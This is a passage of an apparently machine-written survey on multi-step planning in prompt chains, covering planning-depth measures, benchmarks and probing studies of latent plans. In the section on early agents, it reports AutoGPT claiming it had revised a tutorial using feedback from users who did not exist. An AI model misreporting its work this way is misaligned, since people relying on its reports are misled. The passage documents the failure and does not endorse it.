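# Unsupervised multi-step planning in chained prompts to language models: how stable it is and what the evidence shows

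## What is a chain of prompts, and what counts as unsupervised planning in one?

A language model is a program that continues text, for example by answering a question. The text a person gives it is the prompt. A prompt chain is a series of calls to a language model in which the output of one call becomes part of the input of the next. Developers build chains because many tasks are too broad for a single answer, and because software can run a chain through dozens of steps with nobody watching. How well such a run goes depends a good deal on planning. The model has to choose suitable steps before it carries them out, and then keep to them until the end of the run.

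Wu, Terry and Cai (2021), in *AI Chains*, gave an early definition of chaining and a worked example. In the example, a user wants to turn a paragraph of blunt criticism of a presenter, Alex, into friendly advice. A single call to the model returned a mostly impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all three of Alex's faults. The chain used the same model but divided the task into three steps, so each call had less to do. The model first split the criticism into a list of problems (too much text on the slides, no clear structure, no contact with the audience), then listed suggestions for each problem separately, and finally merged the problems and suggestions into one paragraph. The final paragraph addressed all three faults.

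A chain of thought, unlike a prompt chain, is a single answer in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its conclusion. Because it takes only one call, outside software cannot trim, reformat or replace the steps along the way. Plan-and-Solve prompting also counts as a chain of thought, because it asks for a plan and its solution in one answer. The terms are not always kept separate in the literature. *A Review of Generative Pretrained Multi-step Prompting Schemes* (2024), a preprint, describes chain-of-thought prompting as a series of interconnected prompts, which is much closer to a prompt chain.

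Prompt chains are harder to distinguish from agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which code written in advance sets the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. It counts prompt chaining as a workflow. An agent typically runs in a loop: the model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. Strictly speaking, that loop is also a prompt chain, since each output feeds the next input. But in an agent, the model decides how many calls to make, and it receives information from outside. If an agent's code crashes, for example, the agent gets an error message, while a plain chain gets only its own earlier text. An agent can therefore finish a long task despite a poor plan because error messages help it correct mistakes, so its success is weak evidence about planning in a chain without such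 feedback.

### What happens inside one call

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It produces each new token from its context, which is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the model's layers that turns the context into a score for every token in the vocabulary. During the pass, the layers compute long lists of numbers called hidden states.

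Software then picks a token from the scores, and the sampling temperature $T$ sets how much chance enters into the pick. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the only candidates for the next token are "castle", with a score of 2, and "museum", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "castle" 73% of the time, and at 0.5, 88% of the time. At zero, by convention, it always picks the top-scoring token. Wu and colleagues used 0.7 as the default for brainstorming and 0 for sorting things into categories. Each chosen token joins the context for all the later ones, so one odd pick near the start can change the direction of the whole text.

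A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early and influential one.

A plan is a choice of steps and their order, made for a goal before the steps are carried out. Execution means carrying out steps already decided. The model may state its plan in its output or reasoning text (a written plan), or the plan may exist only in the hidden states (a latent plan). Only text passes from one call to the next in a chain, so the second call can use a latent plan from the first only if the text holds enough for the model to form the plan again.

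### Two senses of "unsupervised"

A chain runs unsupervised when no person, checking program or worked example supplies or corrects the intermediate steps during the run. Many chains in practical use are supervised by this definition. Anthropic suggests placing a "gate" between steps, a programmatic check that the process is still on track. In its example, a chain writes an outline, checks it against set criteria and only then writes the document.

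Runs in which the model criticizes its own work or uses tools are harder to classify. SELF-REFINE, one of the methods in *A Review of Generative Pretrained Multi-step Prompting Schemes*, prompts the same model for a draft, then for criticism of the draft, then for a revision. The run is still unsupervised because every correction comes from the model itself. A tool makes a run supervised if it corrects a step, as a test suite does when it rejects faulty code. A search engine that returns a list of hotels doesn't correct anything, so the run remains unsupervised.

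"Unsupervised" can also describe training in which a model learns to produce intermediate steps that nobody labelled. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on mathematics and programming problems whose final answers software could check, which removed the need for human-written solutions. Andrej Karpathy, formerly director of AI at Tesla, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations on their own. R1 and models trained on human-written solutions can both run in a chain with or without a person approving each step. From here on, "unsupervised" describes the run unless the text says otherwise.

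### A two-day trip in three prompts

Suppose a traveller has 200 euros for a weekend in a city. A bed for the night costs 60 and food costs 20 a day. The traveller insists on a boat trip that runs only on Sunday and costs 70. On Saturday the traveller can visit a castle for 15 euros, or 45 with a guide, and would like the guide if the money allows.

The first prompt contains all this and an instruction to write a plan with a budget for each day. The second contains the request, the plan, and an instruction to schedule Saturday in detail, including the tickets to buy. The third adds the Saturday schedule and an instruction to schedule Sunday. Nobody reads the outputs until the chain ends. The person who wrote the prompts did some of the planning by deciding that the budget comes first and that Saturday comes before Sunday. Only the choices the model made within those limits count as its own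 planning.

Suppose the first call returns a good plan, with plain entry to the castle on Saturday and the boat on Sunday, for 185 euros in all. Bed, food and boat cost 170 euros, so the guided tour would have broken the budget. The model could have produced the same text in at least three ways. The price of Sunday's boat may have influenced the choice of Saturday's ticket, which is lookahead. The model may instead have reproduced a familiar pattern, since travel writing often describes cheap weekends with a castle on one day and a boat on the other. Or it may have worked one step at a time, choosing the cheapest ticket for Saturday and then turning to Sunday, when enough money happened to be left for the boat.

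Changing the prices might separate these explanations, but reading the plan more closely will not. If the boat costs 40 euros instead of 70, the guided tour fits the budget, and a model that looks ahead should switch to it. If the boat stays at 70 but the castle offers guided tours for 10 euros that Saturday, a model that takes the cheapest ticket should also switch, and only a model following a script should keep its original choice.

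| How the plan came about | Saturday's ticket if the boat drops to 40 | Saturday's ticket if the guided tour drops to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | guided | guided |
| Recall of a script | plain | plain |
| Reacting to the cheapest ticket | plain | guided |

A real model may well mix these cases, for instance by starting from a script and adjusting it where a price stands out. At any temperature above zero, the ticket can also change by chance, so one run at each price would prove very little.

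### Four kinds of stability

Repeatability is whether the same chain, run again on the same task, yields the same plan and actions. For the trip, one would run the three prompts twenty times and count how often the result is plain entry and the boat. The count depends on what "the same" means, because two schedules can differ in every sentence and still lead to identical ticket purchases.

Adherence is whether the actions taken match the stated plan. If the plan is to buy plain entry but the Saturday call buys the guided tour, adherence has failed. The traveller then has 75 euros left on Sunday and, with 20 needed for food, can't afford the boat.

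Persistence is whether planning stays accurate and keeps to its goal as the chain grows longer. If the weekend becomes two weeks, with a prompt for each day and a larger budget, by day nine the schedule may still read well while the running total is wrong or the plan no longer includes the boat. Transfer is whether planning that succeeds on one kind of task also succeeds on others, such as when the same three-prompt design has to schedule kitchen repairs and the plumber must come before the tiler.

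A chain can have any of these without the rest. At temperature zero, it might plan for "plain entry" on every run and then buy the guided tour each time, which is repeatable but not adherent. At a high temperature, it might produce a different plan on every run and follow each one exactly. It might ignore its daily schedule for the whole two weeks but still keep to the budget and reach the boat, so the goal persists even though adherence fails. A model that recites a travel script could do well on repeatability, adherence and even persistence when the task is a trip, then fail on the kitchen task.

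None of the four assesses whether the plan is good. A chain that overspends in the same way on every run still counts as stable. Low adherence is a problem only when the plan was sound, since departing from a plan can be right if a later call catches a mistake in it.

### From hand-built chains to AutoGPT and BabyAGI

People planned the chains of 2022. Wu and colleagues identified eight basic operations in 73 existing demonstrations of language models, such as splitting a text into points or rewriting it, which a designer could connect into a chain. Their 20 participants each worked on one of two tasks, the rewritten feedback or a set of French flashcards for a trip to Paris, once with a ready-made chain and once with an ordinary text box. Both used LaMDA, a Google model of roughly GPT-3's size and ability. Results were better with the chain about 82% of the time. The study supports breaking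 tasks up under human control, but it does not test unsupervised planning, because the researchers chose the steps and participants could edit the model's output between them. *PromptChainer* (2022) then presented a visual programming tool for building chains by hand.

Developers then let the model write the list of steps itself. Two small open-source programs did this in the spring of 2023. AutoGPT, by Toran Bruce Richards, came out on March 30, and BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, on April 2, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. Both mainly used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The opening prompt stated a goal and asked for a to-do list, and the program then had the model work through the list one item at a time. Nakajima modelled BabyAGI on his own working day, taking the first task, adding new ones as they come up and reordering the list at night.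 The published version had 105 lines of code, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*. Within weeks, AutoGPT had more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, VentureBeat reported.

Fortune (2023) said that BabyAGI could plan and carry out a campaign to win Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, an essay written in the same weeks, argued that a loop that breaks a problem into parts and checks progress on each should make the underlying model considerably more capable, because both abilities are central to human intelligence. The essay conceded that the existing programs were limited and error-prone, but predicted an internet full of such bots within a year.

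Early users' results were closer to the failures in the trip example. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five how-to articles on Windows 11. It listed five topics and wrote the first article, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps before. AutoGPT spent 45 minutes and dozens of steps on a small company website. The reviewer had instructed it to say that the company collects no user data, but its privacy policy said that the company may collect several types. When AutoGPT worked on a tutorial, it proposed gathering feedback from a sample of users, and about ten seconds later it reported that it had revised the text based on their feedback, although there had been no users. In a chain, later steps take a false statement like that as input. A developer quoted by Fast Company Middle East had set an agent to research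 the market for waterproof shoes and watched it drift to shoelaces. He said such agents could not detect when they were going in a loop.

These are anecdotes from a handful of sessions, and nobody counted how often a repeated run went the same way. BabyAGI's code also contributed to the problems, because it prompted the model to reorder its tasks during the run, which encouraged departures from the plan. AutoGPT was not fully unsupervised, because by default it required approval before each step, although a user could approve the next hundred steps with one short command.

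Understanding AI compares the trouble to a problem that the computer scientist Stephane Ross studied in a racing game. Ross trained a network to imitate his driving. Because he rarely left the middle of the road, the network had hardly any examples of recovering from the edge, and each small error took it further into situations it had not learned to handle. A model trained to continue human text may be in a similar position after its first mistake. The comparison is plausible, but nobody tested it on BabyAGI. A later comment on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* gives a different explanation for why progress was slower than expected. People seldom write down all their reasoning, so models learned little about working step by step from ordinary training text until developers trained for it directly, as with o1 and R1. The comment also attributes the slow progress to early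 agents' inability to read web pages properly, a tool fault that better planning would not have fixed.

By the end of 2023 most people had given up on both programs. Understanding AI dates the recovery to the second half of 2024, when better models began to complete multi-step assignments consistently. The measured length of tasks that models can finish has grown a great deal since 2023. Many of the successes are in programming. Anthropic points out that a programming agent can run automated tests and use the results to correct its work, whereas AutoGPT had no comparable check on its privacy policy.

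## What does "planning depth" measure, and which measures mislead?

Planning depth is the number of future steps that influence the step chosen now. The weekend trip requires very little planning depth, because Sunday's boat is the only later step that should affect Saturday's ticket. Researchers also use "depth" for several other quantities, which can have very different values for the same run.

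### One route, six scores

Suppose a courier has to get from a station to a bakery. The left street from the station passes a church, a school, a bridge and a mill and ends at the bakery. The right street passes a park, a market, a tower and a tunnel and ends at a harbour. The prompt lists these ten connections in random order and asks for the route. The model writes 14 sentences of reasoning, following each street for two places, and then picks the left street. It gives the route as church, school, bridge, mill, harbour. The first four moves are right, but the fifth is impossible because the mill doesn't connect to the harbour.

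The same model, when asked to name only the first place without written reasoning, beats guessing on maps whose streets have up to three places, but not on maps with longer streets. A probe, a small statistical model trained on the model's hidden states, can also predict its text up to eight tokens ahead.

| What is counted | Score |
|---|---|
| Steps written | 14 sentences |
| Length of the shortest valid plan | 5 moves |
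| Moves looked ahead in the written search | 2 moves |
| Steps computed inside one forward pass | 3 moves |
| How far ahead activations predict the output | 8 tokens |
| Steps completed without error | 4 moves |

The numbers are invented, but real measurements differ in much the same way. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 manages seven steps inside one forward pass. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a simulated grid-world test that now includes newer models, GPT-5.4's success rate falls to 50% when the shortest plan has about nine actions. The two numbers can't be converted into each other. Xu and colleagues switched the model's reasoning off and counted any depth at which it did detectably better than chance, even slightly.

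Some of the six scores hardly measure lookahead. The five moves are a property of the map and would be the same for a model that guessed. The four correct moves depend on execution as well as planning. The eight tokens may include words that are easy to predict from the format of the answer, and a probe can only detect planning at the distances its designer chose to test. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier probes fixed the distance in advance, at four tokens in one study of GPT-2. Even the two moves of written search may have had no effect on the choice. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), models that searched deeper did not win more games after controlling for the number of first moves they considered.

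### What a valid measure needs

A test of depth must have no shortcut. If only one street left the station, the first move would be obvious whether the bakery was five places away or five hundred. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses lookahead, $L$, instead of route length. Lookahead is the number of rounds of search needed to determine the first move, where each round explores one move further along every open street. On the courier's map, $L$ is 5. If the right-hand street stopped at the market, $L$ would be 3, because only the left street would still be open after three rounds. With a single street, $L$ is 1, however long the street is.

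Very short streets allow another shortcut. If each street had only two places, the list would contain "church–bakery", and the model could find the right first move by looking for the place next to the bakery. Xu and colleagues therefore exclude maps this small.

Depth also has to vary while breadth and problem size stay fixed. A big problem can be shallow. NLGraph, a benchmark of graph puzzles, has a "hard" set in which the graphs have at least 26 nodes, and any two nodes are linked with a probability $p$ of at least 0.3. In a random graph with $N$ nodes, the average distance between two nodes is roughly

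$$\frac{\ln N - 0.577}{\ln(pN)} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For $N = 26$ and $p = 0.3$, this comes to about 1.8. Lookahead can't exceed the distance, so the average "hard" puzzle needs fewer than two rounds of search. DeepSeek's R1 found a valid path in 96% of these puzzles and OpenAI's o3-mini in 99%, but these results are little evidence of how either would do at a lookahead of 20. Separating depth from size is harder than separating it from breadth. Xu and colleagues vary the number of streets and their length independently, but longer streets still put more places on the map. Adding unconnected streets to the smaller maps could fix this by making all the lists equally long.

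Scores need correcting for guessing. With $k$ streets, a model that picks at random is right $1/k$ of the time. If its accuracy is $a$, a simple corrected score is

$$s = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

An accuracy of 50% is worth nothing with two streets and 0.44 with ten.

The model must not have memorised the task. A chess experiment shows how to check for both memorisation and shortcuts. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) labels each puzzle with the shallowest search depth at which Stockfish, a chess program, finds the answer. On the 462 puzzles that needed a depth of six or more, a model that generates video found the first move 42.2% of the time. A rule that looks one move ahead found it 20.6% of the time, copying the most common move from the 16 most similar training positions 18.0%, and choosing a random legal move 4.9%. These were not language models, but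 the same comparisons would work for testing one.

Finally, the deeper steps have to affect the model's choice. To test this, researchers can swap the bakery and the harbour while leaving every connection near the station unchanged. A model that looks five moves ahead should now turn right.

### Counting the steps a model writes

Ô Ăn Quan is a Vietnamese board game in which players pick up the tokens from one position, drop them one by one around the board, and capture others. In *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), three of Meta's Llama models played the game. Each prompt contained the board, the rules, a summary of the previous turn and a playing style such as "defensive". The model returned a reason and a move, and software updated the board for the next prompt. This resembles a prompt chain in which the model does its own planning, except that an opponent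 moves between the model's turns.

Nguyen and colleagues define planning depth as the number of steps generated per move. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated more than 250 steps on some moves. The 8-billion-parameter model reached around 150, and the 3-billion-parameter model mostly stayed under 100. From these counts, they conclude that larger models plan further ahead.

The games were recorded over 25 rounds, or about 50 moves for the two players together, so a depth of 250 can't mean 250 future moves. It must count something smaller, perhaps sentences or single tokens dropped on the board, and a long description of the present position would score as high as a forecast. The count also fell as the games went on. The study suggests this happened because late positions are less predictable, which makes long-term planning harder. But players capture tokens throughout the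 game, so there may simply have been less to describe.

The longer output did not bring more wins either. Playing against the 70B model, the 8B model won 38% of its games and drew 22%, while a second copy of the 70B model, which moved first, won 34% and drew 24%. If each pairing played 50 games, as the step counts suggest, the difference is two wins, which is no evidence that the smaller model plays better. But the roughly 100 extra steps at the peak had no visible benefit. The study also asked another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to classify the written reasons, and it counted 65% of the 70B model's reasons as long-term strategy, against 23% for the 3B model. This classification describes how the explanations sound, and the study did not test whether altering a later position would change the move.

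### Counting the moves in the shortest plan

A planning program can compute the length of the shortest valid plan exactly, but that length is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a language model. In 2023, GPT-4 was no more reliable on Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans had few steps than on those that needed more. Blocksworld asks for a series of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. GPT-4 wrote each plan in a single call at temperature zero, with one solved example in the prompt, so the test did not involve chained prompts.

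One of GPT-4's answers shows how written length and optimal length can differ. The goal was to put the orange block on the red one, which had nothing on it, but a yellow block sat on the orange. Four actions are enough: lift the yellow block off, put it down, pick up the orange and stack it. GPT-4's plan worked but used six, because it also took the red block off a blue one. Neither number measures how many steps it looked ahead. Anyone can solve Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which takes hardly any lookahead. Xu and colleagues avoid Blocksworld because shallow rules like this one can score respectably.

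Familiar wording may also have helped GPT-4. When the puzzle's logic stayed the same but its actions were renamed to words like "attack" and "feast", GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems, and with random names it solved only 12. If it mostly matched patterns in the ordinary version instead of planning, there is no reason to expect it to do better on problems with shorter plans.

Newer models fail more often on longer plans, but not always because they can't look ahead. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B on a version of the box-pushing game Sokoban reduced to a straight corridor, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The solution is to repeat one move until the box reaches the goal. Accuracy dropped consistently once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, even though the player never has a real choice.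 Monti and colleagues suggest that the models miscount the corridor, with small errors adding up over its length. Plan length in this test therefore measures counting far more than planning.

*LLM-BabyBench* partly separates the two. In one task, a model writes a plan, and in another, it works out where a given list of actions leads. On problems whose shortest plan had 21 to 30 actions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid plan 48% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 60%. When they only had to follow a list of 26 or more actions, Claude found the final state 77% of the time and Kimi 93%. So losing track of the position probably explains some of their failures, but not all.

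### When does a planner turn greedy?

A greedy planner takes whichever step looks best at the moment. One way to measure planning depth is to offer a planner a first step that looks good but spoils the result only $d$ steps later. The guided castle tour is such a step, since its harm appears only on Sunday. On the two-week trip, a researcher could vary $d$ by moving the boat from day three to day six or day nine and changing nothing else.

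Suppose a planner adds up the rewards $r_i$ it expects over the next $k$ steps and chooses the first action $a$ with the highest total:

$$V_k(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(a)$$

The tempting action earns 1 point immediately and nothing later. The patient action earns nothing until step $d$, when it earns 10 points. If a planner looks $k$ steps ahead and $k$ is smaller than $d$, it compares 1 with 0 and chooses the tempting action. Otherwise it compares 1 with 10 and chooses the patient one. A planner with $k = 4$ passes every test up to $d = 4$ and fails from $d = 5$ onwards, so raising $d$ one step at a time reveals its depth. With two options, a model that chooses at random picks the tempting action half the time, while a greedy one picks it almost always. The courier's map can't separate those cases, because both streets look equally good from the station. This test can still mislead if the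 model foresees the later reward but gives it too little weight, so the size of the reward should vary too.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on traps of this kind. The model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, had to answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a database. The researchers kept the model and the scoring fixed and changed only the procedure for choosing moves. "Single step" takes the move with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several partial routes but ranks them by the same immediate scores. Lookahead tries out a short stretch of each route before choosing. FLARE, the paper's proposed method, simulates routes three moves long by default, scores each route as a whole, makes one move and then plans again.

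| Procedure | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error | Average step of that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 2.8 |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 3.2 |

Wang and colleagues also forced the first move. All the procedures did equally well after a correct first move and all failed after a trap, which is good evidence that the first choice caused the difference. The experiment is weaker evidence about what models do on their own, because the researchers supplied the planning procedure, and "single step" is greedy by design. A model left to write its own plan might look further ahead. The percentages also combine all the traps, so they don't show the delay at which any procedure becomes greedy.

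*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that choose their own moves in visual puzzles. The agents judged moves by visible progress and overlooked how those moves reduced their later options. Hints and reminders changed the habits they targeted much more than they increased the number of puzzles solved.

Rameshkumar and colleagues controlled the delay far more precisely, though without any bait. They generated graphs with a lookahead between 2 and 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 first steps to choose from, ten graphs for each combination. They tested R1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3, with a few runs of the full o3. Each model had to write a complete path in a single answer, without a chain of prompts. Accuracy fell abruptly at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and at shorter lookaheads when there were more first steps.

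This is not a planning depth of 100, because the models evidently also had trouble looking up connections in a long, jumbled list. They failed on long graphs with a single path, where the lookahead is 1, but did almost perfectly on those when the prompt listed the connections in the right order. In 20 failed runs in which R1 reported no path, it had overlooked a connection partway along in 15 and one of the first steps in 5.

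A second version of the task asked only for the next step of a proof, using rules such as "if someone is cetgu, they are imuack". This comes closer to measuring planning depth, because the model doesn't have to carry out the rest of the path. The reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. It settled near 50% with two possible steps and near 25% with four, as guessing would. The longer problems also contained more text, so even this result may partly reflect trouble with reading rather than a limit on looking ahead.

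## Does a model form a plan before writing it, and how far ahead does it reach?

When a model writes a travel plan that ends with a boat trip on Sunday, it may have chosen the boat trip before writing about Saturday or only when it reached Sunday. The finished text can be the same either way, so researchers look for latent plans in the model's hidden states. They disagree about what counts as finding one.

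### A readable word is not yet a plan

Probes can often predict a model's later text from its hidden states. Dong and colleagues (2025), for example, used probes to predict features of a story's continuation from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, and treated this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that predicting later text this way isn't enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, its output is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but continuing the series takes no planning. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

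Hanna and Ameisen checked this with a version of the story experiment. They gave each model the first sentence of a simple story and told it to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They then used a probe to predict the animal from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, with four possible animals, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.6 to 0.7. They also took the hidden states from a prompt that had led to a different animal and pasted them in at the same position, in every layer. If those states had fixed the choice, the model should have written the other animal. Every model tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

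The sentences showed no sign of preparation either. In one, a "small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but the rest of the sentence would fit a cat equally well. The experiment shows that what the probe read had little to do with what the model then wrote. It doesn't rule out a plan stored at another position in the prompt, because the pasting replaced only one position.

Hanna and Ameisen count something as latent planning only if an internal representation of a word or idea has two causal effects. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write that word or idea later than the next token. In backward planning, it causes the model to write a context into which the word or idea fits. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. That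 would be forward planning but not backward planning, because "is" follows "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital is.

In the weekend trip example, backward planning ensures that there is enough money left for the boat on Sunday. A model with only forward planning could plan for the boat from the start but still include the guided castle tour, leaving too little money for the boat.

### "An accountant"

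The smallest test of both conditions takes two tokens. A model continues the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but the model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun. "A" is far more common in English, so a model that doesn't look ahead will usually write "a".

Hanna and Ameisen gave open Qwen-3 models of different sizes 458 descriptions of professions and objects, each preceded by one solved example. All the models reliably wrote "a" where it was correct. Where "an" was correct, the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, still wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models got some of these cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% right.

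To see what happened inside the models, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that each imitate one part of a layer but represent its computation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They strengthened features that promote the word "an", which raised the score of "an" in the output.

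Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the accountant features affect the choice of article. Switching the features off made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously got right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change to the accountant features had much effect where the right article was "a", presumably because writing the default requires no plan.

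When the researchers froze all the other features, most of the effect of "accountant" on "an" disappeared, so the influence evidently passes through the features for the article rather than through a direct link between the two words. A model may also store "an accountant" as a single phrase, which would require no planning. That explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which the model reads that there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and has to continue with "is 1" rather than "are 1". The 8B and 14B models were always right. Small models worked out the correct number but still got the verb wrong, writing things like "there are 1 dog".

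The ability did not carry over to a similar task in Spanish, where the model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. No model identified more than 60% of the feminine cases, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan one pattern at a time, when the pattern is common enough in training to make planning worthwhile. They also suggest why the ability comes late. During ordinary training, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct one, whatever it predicted. If it fails to foresee "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

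### Rhymes, and how far they reach

The best-known evidence for planning further ahead comes from poetry. According to Hanna and Ameisen, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for "rabbit" that controlled the last word. Intervening on such features changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. This result meets both conditions at a distance of about six words.

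Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in the Qwen models, using 985 opening lines. The 14B model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme. The larger models typically began the second line with little planning. Shortly before the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line. There, active features for the rhyme sound carried it into the second line.

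To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and put in the sound from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line on the new sound about 40% of the time, a fairly good rate given that they rhymed only 60% of the time without the intervention. The wording in the middle of the line also changed, but this doesn't establish backward planning because the change may not have helped lead to the new rhyme.

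To test whether the model had planned each new line around its rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the new line and from the original line it had replaced. They then let the model finish both while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned the new line around that rhyme, the new line should have been easier to finish with it than the original. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. Although it had a rhyme sound available from the beginning, it hardly chose the earlier words to lead up to it.

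In some of the 14B model's couplets, there was a possible sign of planning: a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active a few tokens early, before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while the models were continuing ordinary stories, the larger models more often built a fitting phrase around the word. But few outputs contained the word, made sense and also adapted the phrase, and these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

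The contrast with Claude is probably due to size and ability, since Hanna and Ameisen describe Claude as vastly larger and more competent than the open models whose internals outsiders can study. The tools may also explain part of the difference, because the two studies broke their models into features in different ways. Either way, latent planning in prose and verse has been shown to reach only a phrase or a line ahead, while a travel plan runs to hundreds of words.

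### What a model knows while it reasons

Longer texts call for a different approach. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built a probe called Tele-Lens and applied it to the hidden states along whole chains of thought. For a hidden state $H$, the probe computes

$$\tilde{H} = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((H + e_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{H}L)$$

$A$ and $B$ are small matrices that the researchers train, and $e_\delta$ specifies how many tokens ahead the probe predicts. GeLU is a simple function that lets the probe learn nonlinear relationships. $L$ is the model's unchanged output layer, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities.

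Separate versions of the probe use each hidden state to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. The answer version omits $e_\delta$, and the length version outputs a single number instead of scores. If a model had a full plan early on, the probes should be able to predict all three from its early hidden states.

Of the 12 tasks, three are algorithmic puzzles, such as deciding whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string (parity) or whether a list of links connects two points. Five involve mathematics or logic, and four test knowledge and reading. Xu, Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B as released and a 7B model they had trained on the tasks. The trained model's reasoning was more orderly and far shorter, so a plan should have been easiest to detect there.

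On parity, the probe could not predict the answer until the model had counted the last digit. With one digit left to count, it gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. Right after the last digit, that probability rose to 0.97 in the trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B.

The whole string was in the prompt, so the models could have counted ahead if they were capable of it. When they had to answer without written reasoning, their accuracy was close to chance, which suggests that a single forward pass can't do the count. In their written reasoning, the models keep a running tally, one digit at a time. An incomplete tally is a poor guide to the final answer, because one more match turns an even count odd. But even with only one digit left, the models did not use it to finish the count a step early. In the puzzle with the links, too, the answer became readable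 only when the model had written out a complete path or loop.

On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, the probe could, by contrast, often read the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. This early answer was less accurate than the one the same model gave when told to answer immediately, and much less accurate than the one it reached by reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues call the early answer a gist, meaning a guess based on familiar patterns rather than the result of working through the reasoning in advance. When they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning wherever confidence in this guess was high, it did so on 16% of the CommonsenseQA questions and none of the parity problems, and average accuracy barely changed.

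The other two predictions fit. In the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy declined after that, except in puzzles whose reasoning follows a fixed format. The length of the reasoning was predictable for parity, but only because a longer string takes longer to count. Predictions were poor for the puzzle with the links, where the length of the input doesn't indicate the length of the reasoning.

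Tele-Lens is a probe, so Hanna and Ameisen's objection applies wherever it succeeds. The objection doesn't apply to the parity result, because there the probe failed to decode anything. A more elaborate probe might have found a trace of the answer, but the same kind of probe decoded it almost perfectly one digit later, so the simpler explanation is that the answer was not yet present.

### Do early plans shift and then settle?

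Perhaps models can plan further than this but lose the plan early in a run. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, start from a theoretical result that training a model to predict the next token amounts to training it on whole sequences. A model should then take the rest of its response into account from the first word. To explain why studies find so little of this, they use Bayes' rule. If $I$ is the prompt and $s$ a possible response,

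$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The prior $P(s)$ is how common the response $s$ is among the model's responses to tasks of that kind. The likelihood $P(I \mid s)$ is how well the response accounts for this particular prompt $I$. If the prompt asks for a weekend plan on 200 euros, the prior favours typical weekend plans and the likelihood favours those within the budget.

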